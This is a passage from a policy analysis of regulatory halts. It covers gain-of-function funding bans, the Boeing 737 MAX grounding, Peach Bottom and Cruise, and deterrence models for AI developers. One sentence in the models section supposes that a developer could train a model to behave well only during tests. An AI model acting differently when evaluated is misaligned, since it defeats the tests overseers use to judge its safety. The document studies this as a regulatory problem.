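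The order gave officials 120 days to produce the new policy, but they took more than fourteen months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, replaced the temporary suspension with a ban on federal funding for research that meets the definition. Projects that might meet it go to a new independent review board. NIH will lift the earlier suspensions once the board exists and the agencies have issued detailed guidance, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The guidance was due in mid-November. At that time, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still described the flagged projects as paused.

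A researcher cannot get around the ban by offering better containment. Applicants whose projects go to the board must submit a "risk mitigation plan" showing how they will change their experiments to avoid dangerous gain of function altogether. This may well reduce risk, because an experiment that isn't run can't cause a leak, but it does little to encourage spending on ventilation, training or protective equipment. Allen Segal of the microbiology society ASM told CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, that the country should invest in facilities and training instead of prohibiting research (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

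An institution that breaks the new US rules on high-risk pathogen research can lose its current federal funding and be barred from federal life-sciences money for up to five years. Universities may therefore avoid any research close to what the rules restrict, including useful work. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is meant to discourage all infectious-disease research, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

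### Private work, vague definitions and harmless projects

Funding halts don't affect laboratories that don't need the government's money. Trump's order called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, along with proposals for any new laws the strategy required. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, stopping all such work in the United States will take a new statute, and a working group will explore the options. For now, institutions that receive federal funds must report their privately funded gain-of-function work each year, while those that receive none are only encouraged to follow similar procedures. NIH's draft replacement for its recombinant DNA guidelines would cover many more biological hazards, but it would still bind only institutions that NIH supports (NIH, 2026).

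Officials have also struggled to define what they are stopping. In 2014 they decided unclear cases one at a time. In 2025 staff at NIH's infectious-disease institute listed projects that might count as dangerous gain-of-function (dGOF) research, then removed those they judged harmless. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list, according to an NIH statement that OncoDaily reposted as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, told reporters that the 2026 policy could be too lax or too strict.

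The tuberculosis awards show the harm that broad definitions can do. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is a less likely source of a sudden pandemic than a new flu virus. Huxiu reports that some of the suspended projects studied antibodies and had no direct connection with altering a pathogen. Writing on behalf of 40 organisations, ASM (2025) said the suspensions were holding up treatments and diagnostic tests. Memoli's approach would have been a defensible precaution if NIH had quickly released the harmless projects, but many have now been waiting for well over a year.

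The 2025 suspensions did little to reward careful laboratories, because NIH chose which projects to suspend based on their topic, without considering how well each laboratory contained its organisms. Institutions that had prepared for the 2024 policy gained no protection by doing so.

### The missing comparison

Containment improved after the moratorium that Berg's letter called for in 1974, but nobody can know whether it would have improved without the letter. The scientists who called for the moratorium were already worried, and NIH was a natural source of rules in any case. The 2014 funding pause followed accidents that would have pushed laboratories to improve even without it. A better test would compare containment spending between 2014 and 2017 at federally and privately funded laboratories doing similar work, since only the federally funded ones stood to lose their money. That would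 require spending records that private laboratories have little reason to publish.

The choice of cases can make the power to halt research seem more or less effective than it is. Asilomar became famous partly because the feared disasters never came, and NIH began to relax its guidelines within a few years as evidence grew that most of the experiments were safe. People who cite Asilomar as proof that halts work may be crediting containment with preventing accidents that were never likely. But historians rarely write about laboratories that improve their safety for fear of a halt and so avoid one. If threats work best when nobody has to carry them out, histories of actual halts will miss many of their successes.

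## Case histories of grounded aircraft, a closed reactor and suspended driverless cars

The halts on biological research mostly affected scientists who depended on public grants. A company that sells aircraft, electricity or taxi rides loses revenue every day a halt lasts, so it has a stronger reason to spend money to avoid one. Companies also leave better records, because accident investigators, shareholders and courts can demand them. The records on Boeing, Philadelphia Electric and the driverless-taxi company Cruise show much of what each did about safety before and after a US regulator stopped it.

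### Boeing before the grounding

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo. Larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta until the pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On March 10, 2019, the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157.

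Congressional investigators obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines and others. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, presents their findings. Democratic staff wrote the report and judged Boeing harshly, but they relied heavily on the company's own emails and test results.

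In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from testing of the 737 MAX's electronics to save money. That November, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, activated wrongly in a simulator. He called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents, but investigators found no evidence that it told the FAA. In 2017 Boeing also discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots of disagreeing sensors didn't work on most of the fleet. It scheduled the fix for 2020, and airlines learned of the fault only after the Lion Air crash.

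Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training. Under a 2011 contract, it would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA had required that training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the discounts could have totaled almost $400 million. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring more scrutiny and more training. Boeing thus played down a dangerous system to avoid a training requirement, which is a far milder measure than a halt.

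The FAA had already grounded Boeing's 787 in January 2013 after battery fires, the agency's last grounding of a new aircraft type before the MAX, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). That grounding ended in April, about six weeks before the employees agreed on how to describe MCAS. The 787 fires had killed nobody, and a different team worked on the MAX, but the three-month grounding still did surprisingly little to make Boeing more open about its next aircraft.

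Boeing may have doubted that the FAA would ground the MAX even after a crash. In December 2018 the agency estimated that if MCAS was not fixed, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In January 2019 Boeing proposed that pilots learn about MCAS from printed material, the lowest level of training the FAA recognised.

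### The grounding of 2019 to 2020

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. It issued the grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), under a statute that allows immediate orders in an emergency affecting air safety. The FAA cited wreckage and satellite data that made the two flights look similar, and the "possibility of a shared cause", but did not have to prove what had caused the crashes.

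The order applied to airlines and other operators and required nothing of Boeing. It had no expiry date, and the only condition for resuming flights was a finding that the emergency was over. An airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate. Operators could petition a federal appeals court within 60 days, but most had little reason to challenge the order because passengers feared the aircraft.

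The FAA set the conditions for flying again over the next 20 months. In August 2020 it proposed a list of required repairs, and on November 17 it approved the new design. It lifted the grounding the next day with a notice, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), which required each existing US aircraft to match that design before it flew. Airlines also had to complete maintenance work and train their pilots in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had spent years trying to avoid. The redesigned MCAS compares readings from both sensors, activates only once per event, and can't push the nose down with more force than a pilot can counter by pulling back.

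Boeing (2020) estimated that the grounding would cost it about $18.6 billion, including charges from earlier in 2019. In the fourth quarter alone, it recorded another $2.6 billion for compensating airlines and raised its estimate of 737 production costs by the same amount. It also expected about $4 billion in abnormal costs from stopping the production line and restarting it slowly. Boeing delivered 380 commercial aircraft in 2019, down from 806 the year before, and went from a profit of $10.5 billion to a loss of $636 million.

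Boeing agreed to a $244 million criminal penalty to settle a fraud charge over the certification of the MAX, and set aside another $500 million for victims' families, according to The Daily World's *Boeing suffers huge $11.9 billion loss in 2020*. The grounding cost about 76 times as much as the penalty. If the prospect of losses on this scale were enough to make a manufacturer careful, Boeing should have been very careful from 2020 onwards.

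### The door plug and the production cap

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an unused exit. A flight attendant and seven passengers suffered minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing before the flight.

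The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) traces the blowout to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. Workers opened the door plug on September 18, 2023, to repair rivets, and did not file the required paperwork. Someone closed it the next day, when none of the specialists authorised to do so were working. No inspector checked the plug because there was no record of the opening. Boeing delivered the aircraft a few weeks later.

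The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft for about three weeks, until airlines had inspected their door plugs. It also barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAX jets a month. This cap was a different type of halt, because Boeing could keep selling aircraft but couldn't expand production until the FAA was satisfied with its quality. Catchpole and Shepardson (2026), in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*, describe the cap as unprecedented.

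The cap probably cost Boeing few sales at first. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (2025) reports that Boeing did not reach the cap of 38 a month until the second quarter of 2025. For more than a year before that, closer inspections and a long strike had kept output below the cap. The cap may still have restrained managers who would otherwise have tried to speed up production.

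Once Boeing reached the cap, it had to persuade the FAA to raise it. American Machinist's *FAA Keeping Cap on 737 MAX Rate* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the agency's acting head said there was no current plan to do so, contradicting a prediction by Boeing's chief executive. Yamat and Funk (2025) report that the FAA allowed 42 aircraft a month that October, after inspectors extensively reviewed Boeing's production lines. The FAA raised the cap to 47 in May 2026.

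The FAA also returned some authority over final inspections to Boeing. Since 2019, FAA staff had issued the certificate declaring each new MAX safe to fly. From September 29, 2025, Boeing could again issue these certificates, alternating weeks with the agency (FAA 2025). This lets officials regularly compare the aircraft they check with those Boeing checks.

Boeing hopes to build 52 737 MAXs a month in 2027 (CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*). But in September 2026 it was still struggling to hold a steady 47 because wing production had fallen behind (Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*), so the current limit on output comes at least partly from Boeing's own factory. Nobody outside the company can say how much of its recent quality work it did to satisfy the FAA and how much it would have needed anyway to build more aircraft.

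### Why the grounding did not prevent the second failure

The conditions for ending the 2019 grounding concerned aircraft design and pilot training. Boeing could meet all of them without changing how workers in Renton recorded the removal of a part. The factory's problems predated the grounding. In June 2018, four months before the first crash, a senior plant supervisor named Ed Pierson warned the head of the 737 programme that schedule pressure was damaging quality. Pierson told Congress that when he suggested stopping production, the programme head replied that "the military is not a profit-making organization".

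During the grounding, Boeing created a central safety organisation and a board committee on safety, and Boeing (2021) told investors that it had strengthened its safety processes. It also adopted a voluntary safety management system, a set of procedures for spotting hazards before they cause accidents. But the NTSB concluded that in the two years before the blowout this system was inadequate, failed to identify risks in advance and lacked formal FAA oversight. The FAA had also failed to make Boeing correct "repetitive and systemic" problems with the removal of parts.

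The FAA's final inspections offered limited protection. Its staff were responsible for certifying the Alaska aircraft, but the bolts were hidden behind the cabin wall, and inspectors had no document indicating that they should look there. More inspectors at the end of the line would have had the same difficulty. Making sure that workers recorded what they opened would have helped, but the FAA had not made that a condition for lifting the grounding.

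The size of Boeing's losses may have made matters worse. Its debt almost doubled during 2019, from $13.8 billion to $27.3 billion, and then the pandemic sharply reduced air travel. A company in that position needs to deliver aircraft quickly and has less to spend on training new workers. The NTSB did not blame the accident on Boeing's debts, so this explanation is speculative. But it suggests that regulators can't assume a longer and costlier halt will produce a safer company.

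The lesson for AI is that the condition for lifting a halt matters. If officials withdrew a model because of one jailbreak and restored it once the developer had blocked that jailbreak, they would learn little about whether the developer could find the next one.

### Peach Bottom and the nuclear industry's own institute

On March 31, 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. Control-room operators had been sleeping, playing video games and reading magazines on duty, and their supervisors had tolerated it. Nobody had been hurt, but the commission no longer trusted the people running the plant to respond in an emergency. Its rules let it suspend operation immediately when public safety required it.

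One reactor was already closed for refuelling, so the order stopped the other and kept both shut. Philadelphia Electric could restart them only after the commission had approved its detailed plan for safe operation. This condition covered the whole organisation, unlike the one for the 737 MAX. The first reactor restarted in the spring of 1989 and the second later that year.

Philadelphia Electric's early recovery plans focused on the operators. In January 1988 Zack Pate, president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, wrote to the company that the real failure was in its senior management. US utilities had founded the institute in 1979 to inspect one another's plants, and it had criticised the management of Peach Bottom for years with little success. Within months of Pate's letter, the company's chairman and president had both left.

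The new leaders brought in an experienced nuclear executive from another utility. They retrained operators, recruited more of them to reduce overtime, and put a new layer of managers in charge of each shift. The company did not publish a single figure for the cost of these changes. The halt was much more expensive than the fine. The NRC fined Philadelphia Electric $1.25 million, and the company later paid about $131 million to settle claims by the plant's other owners, who had gone without its electricity.

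Joseph Rees, a political scientist, describes the institute's work in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' reasonable belief that an accident at any plant could ruin them all. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC had similar reactors shut down for modifications and issued no new operating licences for most of a year, so a careful utility could lose money because of another's carelessness.

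The institute used this shared risk to put pressure on its members. Teams that included staff from other plants inspected and graded each site. The institute kept the grades from the public but disclosed them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant had to face colleagues whose businesses he was endangering. The industry's mutual insurer also took the institute's assessments into account. Between 1980 and the early 1990s, the average number of unplanned automatic shutdowns at US reactors fell from about seven a year to fewer than two.

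The fall in unplanned shutdowns is consistent with deterrence, because most of these utilities improved without receiving a halt order of their own. But the NRC was also writing stricter rules after Three Mile Island, operators were gaining experience, and utilities had another strong incentive to avoid unplanned shutdowns because an idle reactor earns nothing. Rees does not claim that the institute could have replaced the government. At Peach Bottom, years of private criticism had achieved little, and the company replaced its leaders only after the NRC closed the plant.

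### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, won permission in August 2023 to carry paying passengers in driverless cars throughout San Francisco at any hour. Later that month, one of its cars collided with a fire engine. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet while officials investigated, and the company agreed. After that request, Cruise knew that the department was willing to restrict its business.

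On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her. It then misjudged the type of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. A human driver in the Cruise car's position might also have hit her, but would probably have known not to move the car afterward.

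Cruise's staff met state and federal officials the next day. An investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The staff tried to play the full video and expected officials to notice the dragging themselves, but a poor internet connection may have prevented officials from seeing all of it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The company also left it out of its early written reports to the federal road safety agency. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency.

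On October 24, the department suspended both of Cruise's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect. State regulations allowed this if a company's vehicles were unsafe for the public or if the company had misrepresented safety information, and the department cited both grounds. The suspension had no time limit, and Cruise had to meet requirements to the department's satisfaction to get its permits back. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide on October 26.

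After the suspension, Cruise recalled 950 cars in November and updated their software so that they would stay still after a similar collision. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other senior managers and laid off about a quarter of its staff. It appointed a chief safety officer and, in 2024, began driving again in several cities with people behind the wheel, but it never resumed driverless service. That December, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, so the suspension was probably only part of the reason.

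Cruise's penalties for withholding information came to about $2.1 million. It paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission and $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. These sums were small for a company that spent billions, but losing its permits stopped its main business.

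A manager in Cruise's position who expected an honest account to bring a suspension had a reason to stay silent, and a more damaging suspension would have strengthened that reason. Cruise stayed on the road for three more weeks because of its silence, but what might have been a short suspension over a software fault then became a dispute about whether regulators could believe anything the company told them.

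Quinn Emanuel's lawyers blamed Cruise's conduct at its meetings with regulators on poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, and a preoccupation with correcting press reports that Cruise had caused the accident. They did not conclude that staff had set out to deceive the regulators, so fear of a halt is only one plausible motive. But the threat of a halt gives companies an incentive to hide faults, whatever these employees were thinking, and in formal models of concealment this incentive is a general problem for safety rules. A regulator can weaken it by collecting crash data directly from the vehicles and promising a shorter halt to companies that report a fault themselves.

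### Safety work before and after each halt

None of the three companies published its safety spending separately, so the best evidence is the timing of particular changes. Most of the changes that investigators and regulators considered important came after the halt, which suggests that the halts prompted safety work much more than the threat of one did. Boeing cut testing hours and avoided simulator training while it designed the MAX. Philadelphia Electric kept its senior managers through years of criticism. Cruise lost its permits before it corrected the software that had caused one of its cars to drag a pedestrian.

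Boeing is a partial exception, because it started to redesign MCAS after the Lion Air crash, four months before the FAA grounded the 737 MAX. It might have done so to avoid a grounding, but it also had reason to fear another crash and more lawsuits. At that stage it proposed a software update and some reading for pilots. By the time the aircraft returned to service, the FAA had also required simulator training, and engineers had changed how the two flight computers checked each other. Those additions are a rough measure of what the grounding achieved, although the second crash would have increased pressure for a better fix even if the FAA had let the aircraft keep flying.

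Histories of halts tend to miss the companies that avoided risks because they feared being halted, but the nuclear institute's record provides some evidence of this effect. Utilities paid for inspections of their own plants and criticised their rivals' managers partly because they feared what the government would do after the next accident. Boeing and Cruise had much less reason to police their competitors, because a halt to one company could leave its rivals operating. Airbus kept delivering aircraft while the MAX was grounded, and Cruise's main rival, Waymo, kept carrying passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco.

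## Models of one developer facing a possible halt

Boeing, Philadelphia Electric and Cruise all knew that a regulator could stop them, yet they made most of their important safety changes only after one did. A simple model of deterrence helps explain how a serious threat can have so little effect. It includes one developer and one state, but no rivals, who would make any delay more expensive.

### When safety pays

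A developer chooses a level of safety, s, which costs it c(s). If the state halts its work, it loses L. The probability of a halt, h(s), falls as safety rises. A developer that cares only about money picks the level that minimises its total expected cost:

c(s) + h(s) × L

The developer should keep spending until the last dollar spent on safety reduces expected loss by one dollar. In symbols, c′(s) = −h′(s) × L, where the primes mark rates of change as safety rises. The condition contains the slope of h but not its height. If officials become ten percentage points more likely to halt every developer, however careful, each developer expects to lose more. But extra safety work reduces that loss by no more than before, so the developer has no reason to do more of it.

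The height of h affects a separate decision, whether to build the product at all. If the expected cost exceeds the expected profit at every level of safety, the developer drops the project.

In an example with invented figures, the developer's choice depends on how much high safety lowers the chance of a halt. High safety costs $200 million more than low safety, and a halt costs $1 billion. An evaluation flags a low-safety model 60 percent of the time and a high-safety model 10 percent of the time, and officials halt a flagged model with probability x. High safety therefore lowers the chance of a halt by 0.5x, which saves the developer $500 million times x on average. This saving exceeds the extra $200 million when x is above 0.4.

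A weaker evaluation might flag 40 percent of unsafe models and 30 percent of safe ones. Even if officials act on every flag, high safety then saves a developer only $100 million and costs $200 million, so the developer has no financial reason to choose it. A careful developer would also face a 30 percent chance of a halt, compared with 5 percent under the better evaluation with x at 0.5, where its safety work pays for itself.

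An equivalent condition is x × L > C/d, where C is the cost of high safety and d is the gap between the two flag rates. In the first example, x × L must exceed $400 million, so the state can make up for a milder halt by being more likely to impose it, or for being less likely to impose a halt by making it more severe.

The developer's calculation depends on flags rather than harm. If training a model to behave well only during tests cost less than $200 million, the developer would save money by doing that instead. A badly chosen test can also reward work the developer wanted to do anyway. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) notes that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability, so a developer may appear to have made its model safer when it has only made it more capable.

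### Halts compared with lawsuits

A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would weigh that harm as heavily as its victims do, and officials would not need to do an evaluation. But a company cannot pay for more harm than its assets cover. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of damage the same as one that causes $30,000. He also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage and then spend too little on making it safe.

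The gap could be much larger for AI. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion can spend $200 million to cut the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The work would reduce society's expected losses by $2.5 billion. But the developer can't lose more than $10 billion, so its own expected losses would fall by only $50 million. Because that is less than the work costs, the threat of a lawsuit doesn't give the developer enough financial reason to do it.

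A halt also can't cost a company more than it is worth. Its advantage is that officials can impose it after a failed test, and failed tests are far more common than catastrophes. In the earlier example, safety work cut the chance of a flag by 50 percentage points, while here it cuts the chance of a catastrophe by only half a point. But a start-up worth $300 million would save at most $150 million by spending $200 million on safety, so it would not do the work even if every flag led to a halt. To influence a company with so little to lose, the state has to require the safety work before the company may operate.

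Shavell also compared strict liability, where a company pays for any harm it causes, with negligence, where it pays only if its precautions fell short. A company with too few assets to cover the harm has a stronger reason to take care under negligence, because proper care frees it from liability entirely, while under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. A halting law could work like the negligence rule by protecting any developer that met a written standard. The chance of a halt would then drop sharply once a developer met the standard, so developers would have a strong reason to meet it but little reason to go further.

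Compulsory insurance is another remedy, since an insurer can pay for harm that the company can't. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve precautions when insurers can observe them and weaken them when insurers can't. Insurers of AI developers would have the same trouble observing safety work as other outsiders do. Requiring minimum assets avoids that problem, but it may shut out small companies that do worthwhile work.

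*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares lawsuits with rules set in advance. It assumes that each company knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only how harm varies across companies. The regulator must therefore set one standard for everyone, which is right for a company of average danger but too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. Lawsuits make dangerous companies take more care than safe ones, but all of them take too little if they can't pay in full or might never face a suit. Regulation is better when those two problems are severe or when companies are much alike. Otherwise, using both is usually best, and the regulator can set a lower standard than it would without lawsuits, because fear of a suit leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it.

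Frontier developers know their own models better than officials do, which favours lawsuits, but the damage from a catastrophe could exceed any developer's assets, which favours regulation. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a companion paper, Shavell concluded that society should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. He assumed in the formal model that companies obey the standard. In practice, the state needs a halt or some other sanction for companies that don't.

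### Testing before release and withdrawal afterwards

The basic model treats safety as something a developer buys, but developers also spend money to find out whether a product is dangerous. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) studies how different legal powers affect that spending. In its model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. The firm pays for tests before release, and the results are public. After release, more evidence arrives at no direct cost. The firm earns the same income from a good product as from a bad one, so without regulation it would release the product immediately and never withdraw it.

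They compared three systems. Under liability, the firm pays damages while a bad product stays on the market. Under withdrawal regulation, officials commit to removing the product once the evidence becomes bad enough. Under authorisation, officials control both release and withdrawal, and the firm decides only how long to keep testing.

To compare liability and withdrawal regulation fairly, Henry and colleagues set the damages so that the firm would withdraw the product at the same point as officials would. Withdrawal regulation then leads to more testing. The firm keeps its full income until the order comes, so reaching the market is worth more to it, and it continues testing through more bad results before giving up. It also has a reason to gather some evidence before release, because a product that only just clears the withdrawal threshold could be withdrawn almost at once. But in the case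 the paper concentrates on, the firm also releases the product on weaker evidence than it would under liability, despite being willing to test for longer after bad results, because waiting delays a larger income.

The best combination depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. If that benefit is large, as with a vaccine, officials should be lenient about approval and withdrawal and should shield the firm from lawsuits, so that it keeps testing. If it is small, they should set the approval and withdrawal standards at the ideal level and add liability to discourage excessive testing. The authors point out that aircraft regulation is lenient, and that the 737 MAX was certified 394 days after its first flight. This leniency fits their theory but was not necessarily wise, since the MAX later had two fatal crashes.

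The model's central assumptions fit some AI risks badly. The firm can learn whether its product is bad but can't improve it, and in the main version the harm builds up steadily and stops once the product is withdrawn. Withdrawing an AI model would not undo a catastrophe or disable a stolen copy.

In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) ask who should look for a product's harms, partly with AI in mind. In their model, a firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its dangers, and investigation makes the product less likely to succeed. The regulator can act only after release. Before harm comes to light, it can look for evidence or try to ban the product without proof, though political and legal obstacles may defeat the ban. Once harm comes to light, it can either remove the product or fine the firm and leave the product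 on sale.

Their main result is that the firm doesn't investigate at all whenever the rules lead the regulator to make the best decisions for society. If the regulator would allow a product of unknown danger to stay on the market, revealing harm would only get the firm fined. If the regulator would ban such a product, the firm could save it by showing that the harm is moderate, but the fines needed to make the regulator investigate properly would take all the firm's profit.

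A credible ban without proof can still make the firm investigate, provided that fines leave it some profit. This works only if the product's expected harm exceeds its benefit to consumers. In one numerical example, that benefit and the firm's profit are both 1. When expected harm is 1.49, the distortions needed to make the firm investigate outweigh the benefits of investigation. When it is 1.65, the benefits are larger, and the firm puts 38 percent of its resources into investigation. In this model the firm can't hide its findings. Cruise's silence about the dragged pedestrian shows why that assumption matters, and Figueroa and colleagues accept that a firm able to hide its findings might investigate more or less.

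### Agreements made under threat

Regulators often use the possibility of a stricter rule to negotiate. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Segerson and Miceli (1998) modelled a regulator that offers a polluter a voluntary deal, with legislation as the likely alternative. Both sides know the probability of legislation, which is fixed. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), they found that with a single firm there is always a deal that benefits both sides. The firm generally promises to cut pollution more when legislation is more likely. If legislation is likely enough, the deal may achieve the best outcome for society. With several firms, each may leave the effort to the others, and the deal can fail.

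If a law would cost an AI developer $400 million and has an even chance of passing, the developer should accept any deal that costs less than $200 million. If the chance is one in ten, it should pay no more than $40 million. Unlike in the basic model, the law's initial chance of passing matters here, because signing the deal reduces that chance to zero. The government would lose much of this bargaining power if it might still halt the developer's work after taking its concessions.

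The firm may also be able to weaken the threat before talks begin. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010), the chance that a law passes depends on the regulator's effort. If the firm has already cleaned up a little, the law would achieve less, so the regulator tries less hard and has to accept a weaker deal. Voluntary action therefore makes society worse off when a negotiated agreement follows, but better off when the regulator can only legislate. By the same logic, an AI company's voluntary safety policy could weaken support for a halting law that would have required more.

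### Why a state may not act on a flag

So far x has been a fixed number, but officials decide whether to act only when the flag arrives. By then, hospitals, banks and government departments may depend on the model. A halt would cost them money and might help a foreign rival, while the harm it would prevent is uncertain. Officials who sincerely threatened to act may no longer want to.

A good safety record can also weaken the threat of a halt. Suppose a halt would cost the country $3 billion and prevent the $6 billion of harm that an unsafe model would do if left in use. Acting on a flag is then worthwhile only if the model is more likely than not to be unsafe. If officials initially put the chance that the developer skipped the safety work at 50 percent, a flag from the better evaluation raises it to 86 percent, and they act. If they initially put it at 5 percent, a flag raises it only to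 24 percent, and they do nothing. But a developer that expects them to do nothing has no reason to keep paying for safety. With these figures, the only stable outcome is for the developer to skip the work about one time in seven and for officials to act on 40 percent of flags.

Developers can also lower x deliberately. Suppose officials would act on 80 percent of flags now, but on only 30 percent once the economy depended on the model. A careless developer's expected loss would fall from $480 million to $180 million. A careful developer facing the original threat would spend $200 million on safety and still expect to lose $80 million, a total of $280 million. If a developer can make itself indispensable for less than $100 million, doing so and remaining careless is cheaper than investing in safety. Spreading a product widely is usually profitable, so becoming indispensable may cost nothing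 extra.

Politics also affects x. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, Glachant (2003) assumed that a contest between green and industry lobbies determines the chance that a government carries out a threat. In April 2026 Arbel argued that rivalry with China had made American politicians reluctant to impose AI mandates and prohibitions. Two months later the Commerce Department's letter took Anthropic's two best models offline, so a government that prefers light regulation may still order a halt.

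Arbel proposes rewards instead, including tax credits for safety research. In the basic example, a credit covering half the cost of high safety would lower the required x from 0.4 to 0.2. Arbel acknowledges that tax officials would have difficulty telling safety research from ordinary product development.

### Automatic triggers, expiry dates and partial halts

A legislature could take the decision away from officials by requiring a halt after every flag. If the developer believed the law would hold, x would be 1 and the developer would always do the safety work. The evaluation would still flag 10 percent of safe models, and the resulting halts would cost the country an average of $300 million per model. When officials decide case by case, the average cost of halts and harm together is about $860 million, because the developer is sometimes careless and officials often fail to act.

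The automatic trigger does better on these figures, but it would be hard to defend politically. If it worked perfectly as a deterrent, every model it stopped would be a safe one that the test had flagged by mistake. Each halt would look like an error, and the developer would ask for an exemption. Legislators could make exemptions harder to get by requiring a public vote or giving the decision to an independent body. They would also need to keep the test up to date, because an automatic rule tied to an obsolete test would consistently halt the wrong models.

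An expiry date makes officials more willing to order a halt because it limits the harm from a mistaken one, but it also weakens the deterrent. Suppose the $1 billion loss comes from a 100-day halt at $10 million a day. A 45-day order, the longest provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, would cost the developer $450 million, and officials would have to act on 89 percent of flags for high safety to pay. The bill restores some of the deterrent by letting officials follow the provisional order with longer, renewable ones if the danger remains.

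A halt that ends when the developer shows its model is safe is better still. A careful developer might clear up a mistaken flag in ten days and lose $100 million, while a careless one would stay shut for the full hundred. High safety would then pay once x passed 0.34, rather than the 0.4 needed when both lose $1 billion.

Partial halts work best when they hurt the developer much more than its customers. The FAA's cap on 737 MAX production let airlines keep flying the aircraft they already had. An AI regulator could similarly stop a developer from training its next model or signing up new customers while existing services continued. Suppose such a measure would cost the developer $500 million and officials would use it after 90 percent of flags. The expected penalty per flag would be $450 million, enough to make high safety the more profitable choice. A full shutdown that would cost the developer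 $1 billion, but that officials would order after only 30 percent of flags, would carry an expected penalty of $300 million, which is too little to do so.

A state may also want to promise not to intervene later. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) considered activities, such as mergers, that are hard to undo and whose effects become clearer only after they begin. They worked out when a regulator should commit in advance not to review such an activity again. The case for this commitment is weaker when a company keeps its AI model on its own servers, because it can easily switch the model off unless customers have rebuilt their operations around it.

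### Arbitrary halts

A developer may fear a halt unrelated to safety, because officials want to punish it, favour a competitor or take control of its technology. Let a be the chance of such a halt. Safety work can affect the outcome only in the remaining cases, so the minimum x that makes it worthwhile rises from 0.4 to 0.4/(1 − a). If half of developers would face an arbitrary halt, officials must act on 80 percent of flags against the rest. Once a exceeds 0.6, no value of x is high enough. Even a state that reliably halted unsafe models could lose its influence over safety by also halting safe ones.

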